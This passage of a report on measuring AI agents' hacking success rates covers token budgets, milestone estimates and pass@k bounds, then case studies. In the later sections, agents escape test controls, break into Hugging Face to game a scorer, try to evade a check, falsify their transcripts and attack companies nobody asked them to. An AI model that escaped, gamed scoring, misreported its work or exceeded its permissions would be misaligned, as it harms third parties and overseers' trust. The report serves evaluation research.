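| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

For the two Astra models, the choice between counting one success and requiring success in most runs hardly matters on this test, because they meet both standards. The intervals are still consistent with some failures.

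The models varied more in how long they took. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in just over five hours, so at least one run must have been much faster than the median. A defender who needs eight hours to notice an intruder might stop a typical run, but would notice the fastest one only after it had finished.

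These success rates apply only to the conditions of the test, some of which favoured the agent. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, so the models began closer to the goal than intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack, and one important Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But AISI expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

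### How the budget changes the answer

An agent can't finish a long attack if the evaluator stops it partway through. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones without a budget of at least 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, the version of Mythos Preview that finished three of its ten runs would have finished none.

The same thing happens on shorter tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from ten million to 50 million tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs at two million tokens might therefore succeed in 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

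A higher success rate does not necessarily mean fewer tokens per success. In that example, if each run used its whole budget, runs of two million tokens would use 40 million tokens per success on average, and runs of 50 million would use about 167 million. An attacker who could restart freely would do better with many short runs, while one who had a single chance would prefer the long run.

AISI and Irregular measured this trade-off on their own difficult tasks. Cost per success was high at low limits because very short runs rarely succeeded. It fell as the limit rose, then rose again as agents used more tokens on runs that would not succeed. Both evaluators and attackers can look for the limit at which cost per success is lowest.

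Short runs can't always replace long ones, however. Ten runs of ten million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but none of them would have finished The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among parallel runs helped least on tasks in environments that keep the agent's changes, such as computer networks. On these tasks, the agent has to repeat in each new run everything it achieved in the last one.

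The benefit of a larger budget varies greatly between kinds of task. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that evaluators usually allow with larger ones, averaging over six models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
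| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

Scores on the software benchmarks rose little, partly because the usual budgets were already large. On AISI's hacking puzzles, all ten models examined were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stopped improving because it was stuck, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

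The token budget also affects estimates of progress. AISI puts the 80% horizon of the leading models at about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which takes 12 hours. Still, the difference is large enough that a horizon is hard to interpret without a stated budget.

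Retries within a run also affect the success rate. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, an agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half of the runs on the non-hacking benchmarks, the agent received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 without it. A run that allows many answers with feedback is already partly a series of retries, so an evaluator can raise the per-run success rate by moving retries inside the run. Such feedback is fairly realistic for hacking, but it would make a test of a laboratory procedure much easier than the real task.

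### Which failures to remove

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a server crash, a timed-out request to the model, or an error in the task. Counting these runs as failures lowers the success rate and makes the agent look less consistent than it is.

Evaluators remove these failures at different stages. Before testing, Li and colleagues discarded tasks with broken tools, ambiguous goals or results that no program could check. They also gave each run its own copy of the database so that an agent wouldn't fail because an earlier run had cancelled the booking. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. The agents' measured accuracy was considerably higher on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50. Their consistency didn't always improve, perhaps because an agent can fail a faulty task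 every time, which counts as consistent.

Other failures appear only during the runs. McFadyen and colleagues repeated any run in which a single request to the model took more than 90 minutes. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by trying a few more times. Retrying after a refusal is suitable for testing the model's ability, but not for measuring how often it complies.

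Removing failures is risky because evaluators have more reason to examine a surprising failure than a success. If an agent succeeds in 30% of runs and an evaluator finds an excuse to discard half of its failures, the success rate rises to 46%. Evaluators can prevent this by deciding in advance which faults disqualify a run and applying the rule to successes as well.

Interruptions may also be more common in runs that were going badly, because failed runs often last until the budget is gone and so have more time to hit an infrastructure fault. GPT-6 Astra had one interrupted run on Zero Energy. Leaving it out gives 11 successes in 11, with an interval of 72% to 100%. Counting it as a failure gives 11 in 12, with an interval of about 62% to nearly 100%. The conclusion is the same either way, and reporting both figures lets readers see that. With three successes in ten and two interrupted runs,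 the choice might change the conclusion.

A run in which the agent runs out of tokens is harder to classify. It counts as a failure if the test measures what the agent can do on that budget, but if the test measures what the agent can do at all, the run shows only that the agent had not succeeded yet.

### From office work to break-ins

Results for two OpenAI models suggest that a model's record on ordinary tasks, which are safer and cheaper to repeat, can be a very poor guide to how reliably it could attack a network. On Thinkingbox-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 61.91% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 58.31%, a difference small enough to be chance. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it could finish.

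There are several likely reasons. An office task fails if the agent changes a single record it shouldn't have, but an attack that obtains the administrator's password succeeds even if it leaves other damage behind. Agents often can't tell when they have made a mistake in office work, whereas a failed exploit is usually obvious, so the agent can try something else. The budgets also differ. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens in a typical run on Zero Energy, which leaves ample room to recover from errors. Training may also have improved one skill much more than the other, just as Claude Opus 4.6 handled shop orders far better than insurance claims.

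Inferring performance on one kind of test from another is uncertain even when both test hacking. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that AISI tested in the summer of 2026, was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI notes that such a record can't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

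Testing GLM-5.2 on harmless projects of similar length could help explain why it lost its way in the attack. If it also lost its way in those projects, the problem would probably be sustaining long work, and a better scaffold might fix it. If it managed them well, a gap in its hacking knowledge would be more likely. An evaluator could use either result to decide what to try next, but not to estimate how often the attack would succeed.

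On ordinary tasks, Li and colleagues raised Qwen3.8-27B's average success rate from 51.70% to 60.78% by training it further with the benchmark's own checks as the reward. Attackers could retrain a hacking agent in a similar way, so a success rate measured at release may apply only to the version the developer released.

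## What can be concluded when every run fails

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times on a test network and every run fails. The agent may still be able to take over the network. If its chance of success in one run were 20%, all ten runs would fail about 11% of the time.

The failures do rule out high values of p. To find the limit, the evaluator looks for the p at which n runs would all fail only 5% of the time:

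(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all ten runs fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit on p, the agent's chance of success on each run, is about 26%. If p were higher than that, ten failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The limit does not mean that p is probably close to 26%.

To show that p is below 1%, the evaluator needs 299 failed runs. Even that leaves a lot of room for a patient attacker. If p is at its upper limit after n failed runs, the chance of at least one success in k further attempts is

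1 − 0.05^(k/n)

| Failed runs | Upper limit on p | Upper limit on the chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | practically certain |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

The upper limit on an attacker's chance of success depends only on the ratio of the attacker's attempts to the evaluator's failed runs. If the two numbers are equal, the attacker could have up to a 95% chance of succeeding, even though the evaluator saw no successes. AISI put the cost of a long run of Claude Opus 4.6 at $85. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $25,000 and 5,841 runs about $500,000.

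These limits apply only to the agent as tested, so a developer who cites failed runs as evidence of safety also has to show that the elicitation was good enough.

### Estimating a rate too low to observe

Few evaluators can run an agent thousands of times on a task that takes hours. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed other ways to estimate the success rate when no full run succeeds. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examines two of them, the milestone method and the "expert best-of-N" method.

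The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent has to complete in a fixed order. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each step, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measures how often it completes that step. The estimate for the whole task is the product of these rates. For an imaginary attack with three milestones, the results might be:

| Milestone | Successes in 100 runs |
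|---|---|
| Get onto the web server | 12 |
| Move from there to the internal network | 9 |
| Obtain the administrator's password | 10 |

The estimate is 0.12 × 0.09 × 0.10, or about 0.11%. If the true rate were 0.1%, 100 full runs would produce no successes about 90% of the time. A single success in those 100 runs would give an estimated rate of 1%, which is ten times too high.

The milestone method is more precise because it tests every step equally often. If the true success rate is 10% at each milestone of this attack, only about one full run in ten would reach the second milestone and one in 100 the third, so the evaluator would learn very little about the later steps. The standard error would be about 0.05 percentage points for the milestone estimate and about 0.3 for 100 full runs. Højmark and colleagues show mathematically that dividing a task into milestones almost always reduces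 this random error, provided that each milestone is necessary to complete the task.

The expert method is for tasks where the agent gets stuck even with milestones. At every step, the model generates several possible actions, and the evaluator sorts them by the probability the model gives them. An expert then chooses the first action on the list that seems likely to make progress. If the expert chooses the i-th action, that step has a weight of

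1 / (i(i + 1))

The weights are 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second, 1/12 for the third and so on. They add up to 1 over an endless list, so they can serve as probabilities. The estimated success rate is the product of the weights of the actions the expert chooses at each step. If a task has four steps and the expert chooses the first, first, third and second actions, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/288, or about 0.35%.

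As a last resort, the evaluator can take a solution written by a person and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each token the agent would have to write. The product is the chance that the agent follows exactly that solution. For 1,000 tokens at 99% each, it is only about 0.004%. This is a lower bound on the success rate because it leaves out all other solutions, even one that differs only in a file name. The true rate could be many orders of magnitude higher.

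### Why the estimates came out too low

Højmark and colleagues compared the milestone and expert methods with full runs on ten tasks. Most of the tasks came from GAIA and involved using a command line, running Python code or solving logic and mathematics problems. They used GPT-4o for most tasks and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo for some easier ones. They ran each task 100 times in full and 100 times from each milestone.

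At first, a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone in the correct order. Under this rule, the milestone estimates were quite accurate. The success rate in full runs was outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task.

The milestone estimates were consistently too low when any run with a correct final answer counted as a success, and the success rate in full runs was outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks. Some of the agents had reached the right answer without completing every milestone in order.

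The imaginary agent from the start of this report shows how this happens. It exploited a flaw in the web server in seven runs out of ten, and took over the network in two of those seven. With these as the milestones, the estimate is 7/10 × 2/7, or 20%. But the agent took over the network in three of the ten runs, because in one run it got in with a reused password instead of the flaw. More runs scored on the same milestones would make the 20% estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal the password route.

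The test favoured the milestone method because the researchers had chosen tasks in which each step depends on the last. Many realistic tasks lack this structure. A programmer can often fix the bugs in a large program in any order, and an intruder may find a way around a step that the evaluator thought was necessary. The method is better suited to a task such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, in that order.

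Still, ten tasks are a small sample, and the full-run rates had standard errors of up to five percentage points. When the agents had to follow the milestones in order, they solved nine of the ten tasks in at least a fifth of full runs. The experiment is good evidence that fixed milestones miss other routes, but it doesn't show how large the error would be for an attack that succeeds once in 10,000 runs.

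The expert method did much worse. Its estimates had little relation to the actual success rates and were always too low. Højmark and colleagues explain the error by comparing the method with importance sampling, a standard technique for studying rare events. A researcher who uses importance sampling draws samples in a way that makes the event more common, and then corrects for this with a weight:

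weight = probability under normal conditions / probability under the altered conditions

If the agent would normally choose an action 2% of the time and an expert's help raises this to 80%, the weight is 0.02/0.80, or 0.025. If nearly every action makes progress, the expert hardly changes anything and the weight should be close to 1. But the expert method never gives a step a weight above 1/2, so an agent that needs no help on a task with ten easy steps would get an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024. Adding trivial steps would lower the estimate further without making the task harder.

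Underestimating is the more dangerous error here, because a developer may conclude that an agent lacks an ability it has. Højmark and colleagues recommend borrowing better methods from the study of rare events in other fields. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) has since applied properly weighted importance sampling to language model outputs. Importance-sampling estimates can still be badly wrong if the altered conditions rarely produce some of the ways the event can happen.

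### What a failed attempt erases

Sometimes the agent fails every milestone run as well. Phuong and colleagues found this when they tested Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra on "Implement paper", a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. The researchers reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that a complete run would succeed.

But an attacker may make many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a record with no successes, called a clean sheet, implies about a whole campaign. It counts each try at a milestone as one attempt, so a full run can contain several.

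They treat the task as a chain of milestones. A success moves the agent to the next milestone. What happens after a failure depends on the task:

- With a full reset, the agent returns to the very beginning.
- If the agent keeps its progress, it tries the same milestone again.
- With checkpoints, it returns to the last point at which the task saved its progress.

The first step of the calculation is to find which success rates the failures leave open. Let p1 to p4 be the agent's chances at the four milestones. All 40 test runs fail with probability

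((1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)(1 − p4))^10

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use 97.5% confidence, so they consider every combination of chances for which the probability that every run fails is at least 2.5%. Among these combinations, the product p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 is largest, at about 0.006%, when all four chances are equal at about 8.8%. One milestone's chance of success could be as high as 31%, but only if the others were close to zero.

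The next step is to count the ways in which a campaign of B attempts could succeed. With a full reset, the agent needs four successes in a row. The last of them can come at attempt 4, attempt 5 or any later attempt up to B, which makes B − 3 possibilities. Each has a probability of at most p1 × p2 × p3 × p4, so

chance of completing the task ≤ (B − 3) × p1 × p2 × p3 × p4

With the product at 0.006%, the calculated risk stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. The formula slightly overestimates the risk, and a computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185.

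If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes no longer have to be consecutive. With an 8.8% chance at each milestone, the agent has about a 0.8% chance of at least four successes in 10 attempts and about a 1.2% chance in 11. The same 40 failures therefore support the conclusion that the risk is at most 1% only if the agent gets no more than 10 attempts.

The gap between the two cases depends on the number of milestones and tests. These are the largest campaigns for which the risk stays at or below 1%, using the formula for full resets and an exact calculation for kept progress:

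| Milestones | Failed runs at each | Attempts if each failure resets the task | Attempts if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

If every test fails, doubling the number of tests per milestone from 10 to 20 roughly halves the highest plausible success rate at each one. For an agent that needs four successes in a row, the highest plausible chance of finishing then falls by a factor of about 14, so the evaluator can allow about 14 times as many attempts for the same risk. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the evaluator can allow only about twice as many.

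In large campaigns, it matters a great deal whether a failure erases earlier progress. To show that the risk over a million attempts at a four-milestone task is at most 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed milestone runs if every failure resets the task, but about 16 million if progress is kept.

In a real intrusion, attackers often keep their progress after a failure. A stolen password still works after the next step fails, unless the defenders notice and change it. A developer who assumed that every failure sends the attacker back to the start would then greatly overestimate how many attempts the test results cover. That assumption is easier to defend for a system that wipes everything after each failure.

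With checkpoints, the evaluator should concentrate the tests on the longest stretches the agent has to complete without a failure. Suppose the only checkpoint comes after the third of four milestones. The agent has to pass the first three in a row but can retry the fourth any number of times, so in a long campaign it would almost certainly pass the fourth once it got there. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that, for small risks and long campaigns, the evaluator should divide nearly all the tests equally among the first three.

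### The assumption behind the bound

The calculation assumes that the agent's chance of passing a milestone during a campaign is never higher than its chance from the starting state the evaluator prepared, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the "transport assumption", and the tests do not check it.

An agent that starts partway through a task, from a state the evaluator prepared, could easily perform differently from one that got there by itself. An agent that has broken into a server may have learned the layout of the network on the way, while one that starts from the prepared state knows only what the evaluator wrote down. The prepared state could also be easier to work from, if the evaluator left the server tidier than an intruder would.

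A milestone estimate can depend heavily on the state a milestone starts from. With the order of milestones enforced, Højmark and colleagues' estimate failed on only one task. The agent rarely passed that task's first milestone, and its successful solutions were poor. The estimate for the whole task was about 0.1% when the second milestone started from those solutions and 4.3% when it started from a solution written by a person. In full runs, the agent succeeded 1% of the time.

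The outcomes of different attempts may also share a cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden factor determines the outcome of a campaign with two milestones. Suppose 5% of networks have a badly configured security system, and the agent passes every milestone on those networks and none on the others. Tests on randomly chosen networks would show a 5% success rate at each milestone. Multiplying the rates gives a 0.25% chance of passing both milestones in two attempts, but the true chance is 5%, 20 times as high.

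An agent that learns from its failures also breaks the assumption, because its chance of success rises during the campaign. One example is the agent that revised its own prompt in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

Finally, the bound requires that the agent can't skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route. Milestone estimates were too low in seven of Højmark and colleagues' ten tasks because this condition didn't hold. Adding milestones can make a result of no successes look like much stronger evidence, as the row with six milestones shows, but each added milestone must also be unavoidable.

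### Predicting 1,000 attempts from a few

An agent tested on many tasks usually succeeds at some of them, and the evaluator can also use those results to estimate the agent's chances on the tasks where every run failed. The aim is to predict pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for a k far larger than the number of runs per task.

Researchers have often predicted pass@k for large values of k by calculating it for small values, plotting the results on logarithmic scales and extending a straight line through them. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why this often fails in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The points all come from the same runs, so they are not independent, and some are much less certain than others. The relationship may also not be a straight line, or may become one only at values of k beyond the data. In the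 paper's tests, the line often predicted success rates above 100%.

Like Tironi and colleagues, they instead fit a beta distribution, a two-parameter curve that runs from 0 to 1, to the tasks' success chances. They choose the parameters that make the observed numbers of successes most likely, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the curve.

For example, one beta distribution has an average p of 1%, with many tasks below that and a few well above it. The average share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is then 99/(99 + k), so pass@100 is 50% and pass@1,000 is 91%. If every task had a p of exactly 1%, pass@100 would be 63% and pass@1,000 would be practically 100%. The average p is the same in both cases, so the prediction depends on the shape of the distribution, especially near zero.

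Kazdan and colleagues also give each new run to the task that looks hardest so far, or to the one with the fewest runs if several look equally hard. Easy tasks need fewer runs because whether p is 25% or 75% hardly affects pass@1,000. The agent will solve the task within 1,000 runs either way.

The researchers tested the method on existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem. The problems came from programming contests, high-school mathematics competitions and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests used to test whether a model can be made to comply. The researchers fitted their curve to at most 10,000 attempts in total, spread over a whole set of problems, and compared its predictions with the full records. Across the models and datasets, these predictions were closer to the true values than those of the older methods. For some models, the mean squared error was less than a tenth as large.

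The method assumes independent attempts with a fixed chance of success on each task, so it doesn't cover agents that learn from their failures. It also needs some successes. If an agent fails every run on every task, the best-fitting curve puts the chance of success on each task at practically zero and predicts that the agent will never succeed, however many attempts it gets.

A more basic objection is that one run per task may not be enough to determine pass@10. If an agent tries each task once and solves half of them, its average pass@10 could be anywhere from 50% (it always solves the same half) to 99.9% (it has a 50% chance of solving each task). A second run on each task would narrow that range, but testing more tasks once each would not.

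Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. With n runs per task, the results determine average pass@k for k up to n. For larger k, the results are usually consistent with a range of values, even with an unlimited number of tasks. A method such as Kazdan and colleagues' produces one value from that range by assuming a shape for the curve.

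Singh and Singh used the same kind of records to measure the range for four combinations of model and test. With 16 runs per task, the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst. More runs per task often narrowed the range a great deal, and 64 runs per task left almost no uncertainty for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

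For GSM8K, the share of unsolved problems predicted from the beta distribution was too low by a factor of at least 85. The resulting error in pass@1,000 was tiny, because only about 0.2% of the problems would remain unsolved on average. In the other three cases, the predicted share was somewhat too high. An evaluator who relies on the curve can therefore either overestimate or underestimate an agent.

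Singh and Singh give a cruder bound that doesn't require an assumption about the shape of the curve. If u is the expected share of tasks with no success in n runs, the share still unsolved after k attempts is between u^(k/n) and u. For example, if an agent has no success in ten runs on 60% of tasks, between 0.6% and 60% of the tasks will still be unsolved after 100 attempts, so its average pass@100 is between 40% and 99.4%.

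The bound also applies when every run fails. Suppose an evaluator picks 20 tasks at random from a large collection and runs the agent ten times on each, and all 200 runs fail. The one-sided 95% lower limit on u is 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%. The average pass@100 for tasks in the collection could then be as high as 1 − 0.86^10, or about 78%. The evaluator would get the same limit from 200 failed runs on a single task.

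## What a single successful episode shows

An account of one successful attack by an agent shows that the outcome was possible for that agent, with those tools, in those conditions, but not how often the agent would succeed. Barnett and Thiergart's lower bound rests on results of this kind, so it doesn't give a success rate. Medical case reports have the same limits. Doctors can learn from a report on one patient that a drug may cause some side effect, but not how many patients will suffer it.

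Suppose two agents have each broken into a company once. The first succeeds in half of its attempts and made two attempts. The second succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and made 1,000. On average, each would succeed once in that many attempts, and the accounts of the two break-ins could be identical. Even if an evaluator knows that an agent succeeded on its only attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

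Failures are also harder to count than successes. The victim of a break-in may investigate and publish the findings, while a failed attempt may leave only a line in a log that nobody reads.

### How to assess an episode

An investigator can learn more from an episode by working through five steps:

1. Verify the outcome with evidence from the victim or the affected system, because an agent may report a success that never happened.
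2. Reconstruct the record of what the agent did, and look for gaps and alterations.
3. Count the attempts, including failed ones and those by other copies of the agent.
4. Separate the agent's contribution from human help, luck and faults in the test set-up.
5. Repeat the episode many times from the same starting point, in a safe copy of the original conditions.

Without the last step, the investigator usually has an explanation of one success and no good estimate of how often it would happen again.

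### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, some agents got around these controls and found login credentials that other people had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running commands on one part of the system to administrator-level access in under 13 hours.

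Two companies recorded the outcome separately, so it is hardly in doubt. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack.

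Whether the agents succeeded, however, depends on the success condition. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how ExploitGym scored its tasks. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for a general way to cheat.

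Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret text that counted as proof of success. They believed that a second check, which OpenAI had never switched on, would catch them if they submitted the text, so they kept looking for a way to fool it. They hadn't found one by 13 July, when METR's investigation period ended, so they failed at what they were trying to do even though the intrusion had succeeded.

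The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which they think cover a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. Some agents had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contain faked results, although all the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The investigators couldn't read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The break-in is therefore much better established than what particular agents were thinking.

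### One episode, many attempts

The agents communicated through an improvised message board on a service that OpenAI used to supply them with software. About 700 joined the attack. That number can give very different rates:

| Group of agents | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | over 90% |
| Used the board at some point | about 1,200 | about 58% |
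| Launched in the tests | tens of thousands | a few percent at most |

An agent that found the board early was very likely to join, but most agents never used it. These percentages measure how often agents took part, whether or not they contributed anything. None of them is a success rate, although a headline could use any of them.

Dividing one break-in by 700 agents would give a rate of about 0.14%, which would be just as misleading. The agents shared credentials, tools and discoveries, and once one agent had found a weakness, others could repeat the method from its description. They were not making 700 independent attempts, so pass@k, which assumes independence, can't describe their results.

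The evaluator could instead count the whole group as one attacker that made one successful attempt, but would then have to decide whether earlier incidents belong to the same campaign. OpenAI traces related behaviour back to the spring. An agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the same software service on 8 May, and others succeeded by 26 May. In late June, agents took control of the service itself, and their activity disabled it on 4 July. None of these agents was attacking Hugging Face's production systems, so the decision depends on whether the evaluator is studying escapes from a test or break-ins at that company.

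METR's investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose. One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms. The dates affect the count because an investigation that covers a period starting just before a success will usually miss earlier failures.

It is also unclear whether the ability belonged to single agents or to the group. METR thinks the group reached some milestones in its work on cheating that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would inform the others. But OpenAI attributes the main chain of the Hugging Face break-in to one instance of its internal research model. That agent still had credentials and ideas from the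 board, so its success doesn't show that it could have done the same alone.

### What the agents contributed

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw, and many recognised that the attack was not allowed. But people accidentally helped them. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the software service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

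Luck may have helped too. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. In another week there might have been none, and a single episode can't show whether the agents would then have given up or found another way in.

Faults in the test explain much of why the agents began looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's tests include 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Agents may simply have searched longer on hard tasks, since OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets used the board more often. Either way, far fewer agents would probably have taken part if every task had been solvable.

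The choice of model may have mattered as well. OpenAI had trained the internal research model to be highly persistent, and METR estimates that it powered about 95% of the agents involved, with GPT-5.6 Sol powering the other 5%. Comparing how likely each model was to attack would also require the number of agents launched with each, so these shares don't show that the research model was 19 times as likely to do so.

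### Running it again

The investigators couldn't repeat the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to the research model after the incident. OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers couldn't use it. That was a sensible precaution, but it left the success rate unknown. METR has since called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

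Anyone repeating the episode would also have to choose a starting point. Starting with fresh agents and no message board would measure how often the whole chain of events recurs. Starting with an agent that has just found an active board would measure how readily agents join in, and starting with one that already holds working credentials would mostly measure hacking skill. The three rates could differ widely, and an evaluator who reported the last as the chance of another Hugging Face attack would greatly overestimate that chance.

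A related OpenAI test measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI's customers use. This is good evidence that the test conditions contributed to the attack. But a hundredfold fall could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. At 0.5%, about 100 agents in a test of 20,000 would still compromise something, and one of them might be enough.

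### Breaches through an open door

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, the model broke into real systems belonging to other companies. Three companies were affected, one of them in four of the six runs.

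The set-up contributed much more here than at OpenAI. The tests asked Claude to break into fictional companies, and the instructions said that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular. The models didn't have to escape from anything, and the break-ins relied on basic techniques. These episodes show that the models could breach some poorly protected companies, but provide little evidence about whether they could get out of a properly sealed test.

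Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the total covers many tests in which the model may never have come across a suitable real target. In the test behind four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. The rate for that test depends on how many times Anthropic ran it, which Anthropic doesn't say. Four breaches in ten runs would be 40%, and four in 1,000 would be 0.4%.

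A single run can also contain many attempts. In one of the six, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before it breached one company. Evaluators need to count targets to learn how many companies are at risk, and runs to learn how often an agent attacks at all.

The models also reacted differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself otherwise, and a newer research model stopped. This is consistent with newer models behaving better, but each model faced a different situation, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions. A fair comparison would put all three models in the same situation many times.

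By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic found these intrusions only because it went back through its records. Public reports can therefore miss successes as well as failures.

### Rates for attacks nobody requested

AISI has published results that include the total number of runs. In 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. About 8% of runs included at least one such action, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 runs would overstate this share at 16%, because some runs included more than one action.

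In a separate, fully simulated test, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and nobody had asked either model to attack those targets.

These figures measure propensity as well as ability, because the agent has to decide to attack and then carry the attack out:

rate of unrequested attacks = share of runs in which the agent tries × share of those tries that succeed

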